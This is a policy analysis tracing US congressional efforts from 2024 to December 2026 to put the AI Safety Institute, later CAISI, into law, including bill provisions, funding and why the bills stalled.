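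ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized the main appeal, a letter of October 21 (ITI and ARI 2024). They and more than 60 other companies, universities and groups urged the four leaders to authorize the institute before the Congress ended. The signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the consumer group Public Knowledge. They repeated the July letter's warning about losing leadership to other countries. They also wanted the institute to focus partly on testing models before release, which H.R. 9497 did not mention. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "the single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass that year.

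Ten days later the trade group TechNet (2024) endorsed both bills and asked that the institute focus on measurement science. But first on its list of priorities was a request for Congress to override state AI laws. TechNet was tracking 473 AI bills in the states.

Eleven groups wrote again on November 21, after the election, in a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). They put more weight on danger this time, naming fraud, hacking, terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents." The Future of Life Institute signed the letter despite having many criticisms of both bills, so it evidently preferred a flawed law to none.

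The best remaining chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill that Congress passes every year and to which members often attach unrelated measures. A week after the election, Axios (2024) reported that the House and Senate were negotiating over which AI measures to include, and that bills from the House Science Committee's September markup were among the top contenders. In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Obernolte mentioned the defense bill as one possible vehicle and was "very optimistic" and "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would move. Lieu thought there was "a reasonable shot."

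Negotiators released the final defense text on December 7. It did not include the institute, according to a newsletter from the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group (2024). Accounts of the talks describe an effort to add the institute to the defense bill, but they do not mention a formal amendment containing the text of either institute bill. Biden signed the defense bill on December 23, according to Mintz's *Report on AI Copyright Issues Delayed, Trump Builds AI Team* (2025).

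### Why the bills stalled

The best-supported explanation is that a few Republican senators objected. On December 12, Axios (2024) reported that lawmakers had hoped to put several AI measures, such as S. 4178, into must-pass legislation but could not because a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, held out. Cruz told Axios that he saw the measures as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation, much as he had argued in July.

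Cruz's objection carried unusual weight because he was the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, and negotiators usually add outside measures to the defense bill only if the leaders of the committees responsible for them agree. The final bill did include other civilian technology programs, among them up to $500 million for regional technology hubs and over $3 billion for replacing Chinese telecommunications equipment (Axios, 2024). Measures from the same committee could therefore get into the defense bill when its leaders did not block them.

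A new name might not have satisfied Cruz, because by 2024 he was objecting to the institute's work and to the outsiders who took part in it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should register as a foreign agent, partly because it seemed to have helped shape NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models. He also pointed to the group's membership in the institute's consortium.

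But some Republicans supported the institute. Mike Rounds and Roger Wicker had joined S. 4178 as cosponsors, and Obernolte and Lucas were leading the House effort. Young told Axios that no one had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy, but Cruz had made one in July when he warned about regulatory capture.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer blamed the election. In a floor speech on December 10, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), he said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that their committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. He said they felt good about it until November, when Senate Republicans "chose to walk away." Schumer was not a neutral witness, and he was speaking about AI legislation in general and did not mention the institute. But others had predicted much the same thing. Axios wrote in November that Republicans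 had little reason to make deals when they could wait until they controlled both chambers. In Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought that lawmakers might "hit pause" because of Republican concerns that the institute's remit was too broad.

Cruz's opposition was already plain in July, so the election cannot have caused it. But the election did make delay more attractive to him, because he would take over the committee in January and could then write his own bill or none. He was probably waiting for this, though that is inferred from the timing. The election does not seem to have discouraged the House sponsors, since Obernolte was still confident after it.

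The differences between the texts probably mattered less. The October letter had told the leaders that the chambers "must come together on final legislation," and the two committees never published the combined text they needed. But the staff had described the disagreements as manageable, and nobody involved publicly blamed those disagreements for the failure. Money was also in dispute. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the AI task force, told NOTUS that Republicans never wanted to support anything that might spend money or look like regulation, and that without more funding a bill was "just noise." But H.R. 9497 authorized only $10 million, and House Republicans had already accepted that.

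Cantwell's delay in reporting S. 4178 mattered less than it seems. She reported the bill on December 18, twenty weeks after the markup, eleven days after the defense text came out, and sixteen days before the Congress ended. An earlier report would have made a separate Senate vote easier to schedule, but including the language in the defense bill did not require a report, because negotiators can insert language that no committee has formally reported. The House committee was even slower. On the day Cantwell acted, the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) still listed H.R. 9497 as "ordered reported," and the bill tracker in AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) shows no action after September 11.

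The Senate was also short of time. Axios counted 24 legislative days left after the election and expected Senate Democrats to spend many of them confirming Biden's judges. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule until January, and in his December 10 speech he turned to nominations before AI. On Election Day, Axios (2024) had suggested that he might still bring an AI package to the floor to highlight Republican inaction, but he did not, partly because he put other business first. A single determined senator can use up days of floor time, as Cruz, who opposed S. 4178, could have done if Schumer had brought it up for a separate vote.

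None of this fully explains why the House never voted on H.R. 9497. Republicans controlled the chamber, the committee had approved the bill without a recorded vote against it, and the House has a quick procedure for bills that two-thirds of members support. Cruz had no vote there. Johnson had told Axios that he was wary of "red tape" around AI, which may have been a reason. Alternatively, House leaders may have been holding the bill for the package with Schumer. Neither Johnson nor the sponsors publicly explained why there was no vote.

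When the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, S. 4178 was on the Senate calendar and the House committee had not yet filed its report on H.R. 9497. Young had already said he would reintroduce his bill.

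## The bills of 2026 and where they stand

Senator Todd Young reintroduced his bill in February 2026, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the change reflected the Trump administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth of the technology. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

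Congress kept funding the office without authorizing it. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, as Roll Call reported, the same figure as in 2024. That amount is a ceiling, so the Commerce Department could spend less.

### The Senate bill returns as S. 3952

Young introduced the new version on February 26 with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, the same four senators who had started the 2024 effort. Young now led because Republicans controlled the Senate. Most of the CAISI section in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) repeats what the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. The section still authorizes no money and has no end date. Its confidentiality rule is unchanged, so CAISI could not share a company's confidential test results with the Pentagon, even if they were alarming.

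The clearest change is that the list of functions has grown to 17 items. CAISI would help federal agencies run their own evaluations, hold meetings on evaluation methods twice a year, examine weak points in the supply of computer chips, and list occupations that need AI training. It would also study safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats. In *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Sen. Todd Young's office, the sponsors attribute the revisions to President Trump's AI Action Plan and the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office. The bill provides no money for the added functions, and some, such as the occupations list, have little to do with testing AI models.

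The sponsors dropped the 2024 bill's limits on federal policies concerning race, sex and AI bias, as well as the nonprofit foundation that would have raised private money for NIST. Dropping the limits should make the new bill easier for Democrats to support. Republicans may also have needed them less once their own president controlled agency policy. The new bill keeps the rules on temporary fellows in government, which match one of Ted Cruz's old complaints. Cruz was among the Republicans who kept its predecessor out of the 2024 defense bill, and he now chairs the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate referred the new bill.

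### CAISI in two larger House packages

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the next bill, H.R. 8516, on April 27 with Jay Obernolte as cosponsor. Section 101 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) is largely Obernolte's 2024 bill, updated to name CAISI. The section keeps the six-year limit and would authorize $10 million for fiscal 2027 and nothing after that. One committee had already approved the provision in 2024, but the new bill also covers subjects from deepfakes to tax credits, and the House referred it to seven committees, which is a slow route.

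On June 4 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious plan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is introduced as a bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2029. CAISI could also collect fees from large AI developers and the auditors it licensed.

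The licensing power would change CAISI's role by giving it a part in a system of compulsory audits, backed by fines of up to $1 million a day. CAISI's own technical guidelines would remain voluntary. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organization. The auditor would check whether the company was following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks and whether the plan was good enough. CAISI would license these auditors, receive their reports, and revoke the license of any that lacked independence or used obsolete methods. Developers would also have to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

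In exchange, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply to AI companies. But Trahan's office said the override would cover the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Her office argued that rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

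Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Carson had campaigned in 2024 to put the institute into law, but he opposed this plan even though it would give the same office ten times its current funding, so the override evidently mattered more to him. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify displacing state safeguards.

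The two critics have a reasonable concern about timing. State laws would give way to a federal system run by an office that would first have to hire staff, write licensing rules and find competent auditors. If that took two years, the federal system would be fully working for only one year of the override. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but called the auditing rules "aggressive" and a risk to trade secrets, according to a story carried by ArcaMax.

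On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's narrower override of state laws. The new version may be worse for CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the office in charge would be underpowered and would probably have fewer resources than the June draft offered CAISI.

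### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte also had a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee marked up on June 25. It would put CAISI into law without licensing auditors or overriding state laws, so it avoided the dispute over the June draft. The committee considered a substitute text that Obernolte offered, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

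The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials. The table of contents still has "Standards" in the name because the drafters missed that reference. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the center and three months to appoint a director. Unlike Obernolte's 2024 bill, the substitute does not use the word "safety," and it describes the center's work as measuring risks to national and economic security.

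Companies could sign voluntary agreements for the center to test their systems, in classified conditions if necessary, for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The center would also look for ways to stop people from tampering with models, stealing them or bypassing their safeguards. It would compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and check whether companies were adopting voluntary standards. The bill gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, and the House Science Committee said this would preserve NIST's nonregulatory role.

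The bill leaves NIST to define which AI systems the center would cover. NIST would have 180 days to publish a definition, working with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. Leaving the definition to NIST lets officials keep up with the technology, but it also lets an administration that dislikes the work define the systems narrowly. The director could examine any other "relevant" system, but would not have to. A model that escaped its operators' control would fit the bill's categories if it threatened national security, although the bill never mentions loss of control.

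The director would have more influence inside the government than under the earlier bills. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency, and would have to report the results to Congress.

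#### Company data and publication

Information that a company gave the center would be exempt from public-records requests, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Unlike the Senate bill, the substitute does not stop the center from sharing the information with other agencies. The center could therefore warn the Pentagon about a dangerous model, which makes this version more useful for national security. But the ban on using the information for regulation makes no exception for urgent dangers, a weakness it shares with the 2024 House bill.

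The director could publish the center's evaluations but would not be required to. This permission covers general evaluations, while a separate clause deals with tests done under voluntary agreements, so it is unclear whether the center could publish a bad result from one of those tests if the company objected. Publications would go through NIST's internal review, but only where the director found that "practicable and appropriate." This partly answers the committee's 2023 complaint about poorly reviewed research, but it gives the director broad discretion to skip the review. The committee also complained about how outside researchers were chosen for funding, and the substitute sets no rules for that.

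Congress would get more information than the public. Each year the Commerce Secretary would report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees on the center's budget, goals and measures of success. Unlike the report in the 2024 House bill, this one would also compare American and foreign AI, describe gaps in staffing, and assess dangerous capabilities that AI systems have or might plausibly gain in the coming years.

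#### Staff and amendments

The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The Commerce Secretary could appoint other staff as needed. But the limit of 15 applies to everyone hired "under this subsection," which also contains the general hiring power, so a strict reader could take it as a limit on the whole staff. The sponsors almost certainly meant only the experts, and they could fix this by changing one word.

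Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit on experts but withdrew it, conceding that the right number was not yet clear. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to raise the authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities but admitted that nobody yet knew how much it needed. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

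Chairman Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted more than $20 million and promised to work with the sponsors on the figure. But he said the committee should avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill." He presumably feared that a larger sum would lose votes on the floor. The committee's Republican chairman had defended the spending limit in 2024, whereas this time the two leading Republicans agreed that the figure was too low but left it in the bill.

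The committee adopted three amendments by voice vote, from Democrats Bill Foster, Valerie Foushee and George Whitesides. Foushee and Zoe Lofgren withdrew one other amendment each. The committee then approved the bill unanimously. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists the outcome of each amendment but does not describe what the amendments would do.

### What the money would amount to

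| | Amount per year | Fiscal years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| S. 3952 | No sum for CAISI | None | None |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million | 2027 | $10 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 2027–2029 | $300 million, plus fees |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 2027–2032 | $120 million |

Only the first row is an appropriation. H.R. 9363 would authorize twice that amount each year, and the June draft would authorize ten times that amount. Over the three years that both cover, H.R. 9363 would authorize $60 million and the draft $300 million. The six-year total for H.R. 9363 is 40 percent of the draft's three-year total.

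Part of the $120 million is also for a period when the center would no longer exist in statute, because the whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, just before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031. That is about three months into the sixth year of funding, fiscal 2032, which starts on October 1, 2031. The center would have $100 million for the five full fiscal years, plus perhaps $5 million if it spent the last $20 million evenly. Congress could renew the law before it expired.

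### The Senate turns to mandatory rules

The bills that would codify CAISI rely on voluntary testing, but by September some senators were considering much stronger measures. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill. An Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motive.

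*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. CAISI does the Commerce Department's AI testing, so it would be the obvious office to check a developer's proof, but the negotiators had not published a text that gave it the job.

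Cruz's part in these talks is surprising because he opposed even a voluntary institute in 2024. He is still interested in overriding state laws, which partly explains the change. An override needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and a safety bill might attract them.

On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter, published by ARI (2026), cites incidents involving AI agents over the summer and whistleblower accounts. Its signatories include ARI, the Future of Life Institute, Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which all backed a voluntary institute in 2024 but now regard voluntary cooperation as inadequate. A bill like H.R. 9363 therefore matters less to them than it would have two years earlier.

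The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session after the election.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The order makes CAISI's name awkward because it contains "AI." The Commerce Department could rename CAISI again on its own authority, as it did in 2025, but if Congress had already written the name into law, the department would have to ask Congress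 to change it. Trump also cannot use an executive order to change the definition of artificial intelligence in the 2020 act, on which the CAISI bills rely.

Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's ranking member, was not part of Thune's negotiations. She released her own six-point framework on October 7, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under her framework, NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, including safeguards against loss of control and against agents escaping their test environments. The government and outside groups would test those models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents.

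The framework goes far beyond S. 3952, which Cantwell cosponsored in February and which keeps testing voluntary. It would have NIST write binding standards instead of voluntary ones, a change Cruz warned about in 2024. But it has no legislative text or budget, and it leaves penalties to be decided later. A committee aide said it might become several bills.

### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9363 has advanced the furthest of these bills, as far as is known, with a committee vote in June. To become law before January 3, it would need to pass the House and then the Senate, where negotiators have been working on something quite different. Its sponsors also still have to agree on the amount of money, a decision they postponed in June. They could try to attach the text to the annual defense bill, as the institute's supporters tried to do in 2024. CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027 depends separately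 on the spending bills.

The November elections have given some Democrats a reason to wait. Their party takes over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress is already asking the new Congress for AI safety standards. Control of the Senate would allow Cantwell to return as chair of the Commerce Committee and bring up her own proposals. In 2024, Republicans were the ones who could expect better terms by letting the bills die. If their bills fail this month, Obernolte and Young will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where more members may want compulsory testing.
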